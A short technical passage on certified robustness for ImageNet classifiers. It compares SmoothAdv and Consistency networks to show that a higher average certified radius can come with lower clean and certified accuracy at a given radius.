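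A network can have a higher average certified radius (ACR) than another but lower clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy at a given radius. On ImageNet, the SmoothAdv network at σ = 1.0 has an ACR of 0.999, with 39.8% clean accuracy and 32.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The Consistency network at σ = 0.5 has an ACR of only 0.800, but its accuracies are 57.2% and 42.2%. SmoothAdv has the higher ACR because it certifies some images at radii the Consistency network can't reach, and one image certified at radius 3 adds as much to the average as six at radius 0.5. A user who expects attacks of at most 1.0 gains nothing from those larger radii and would be better served by the Consistency network.
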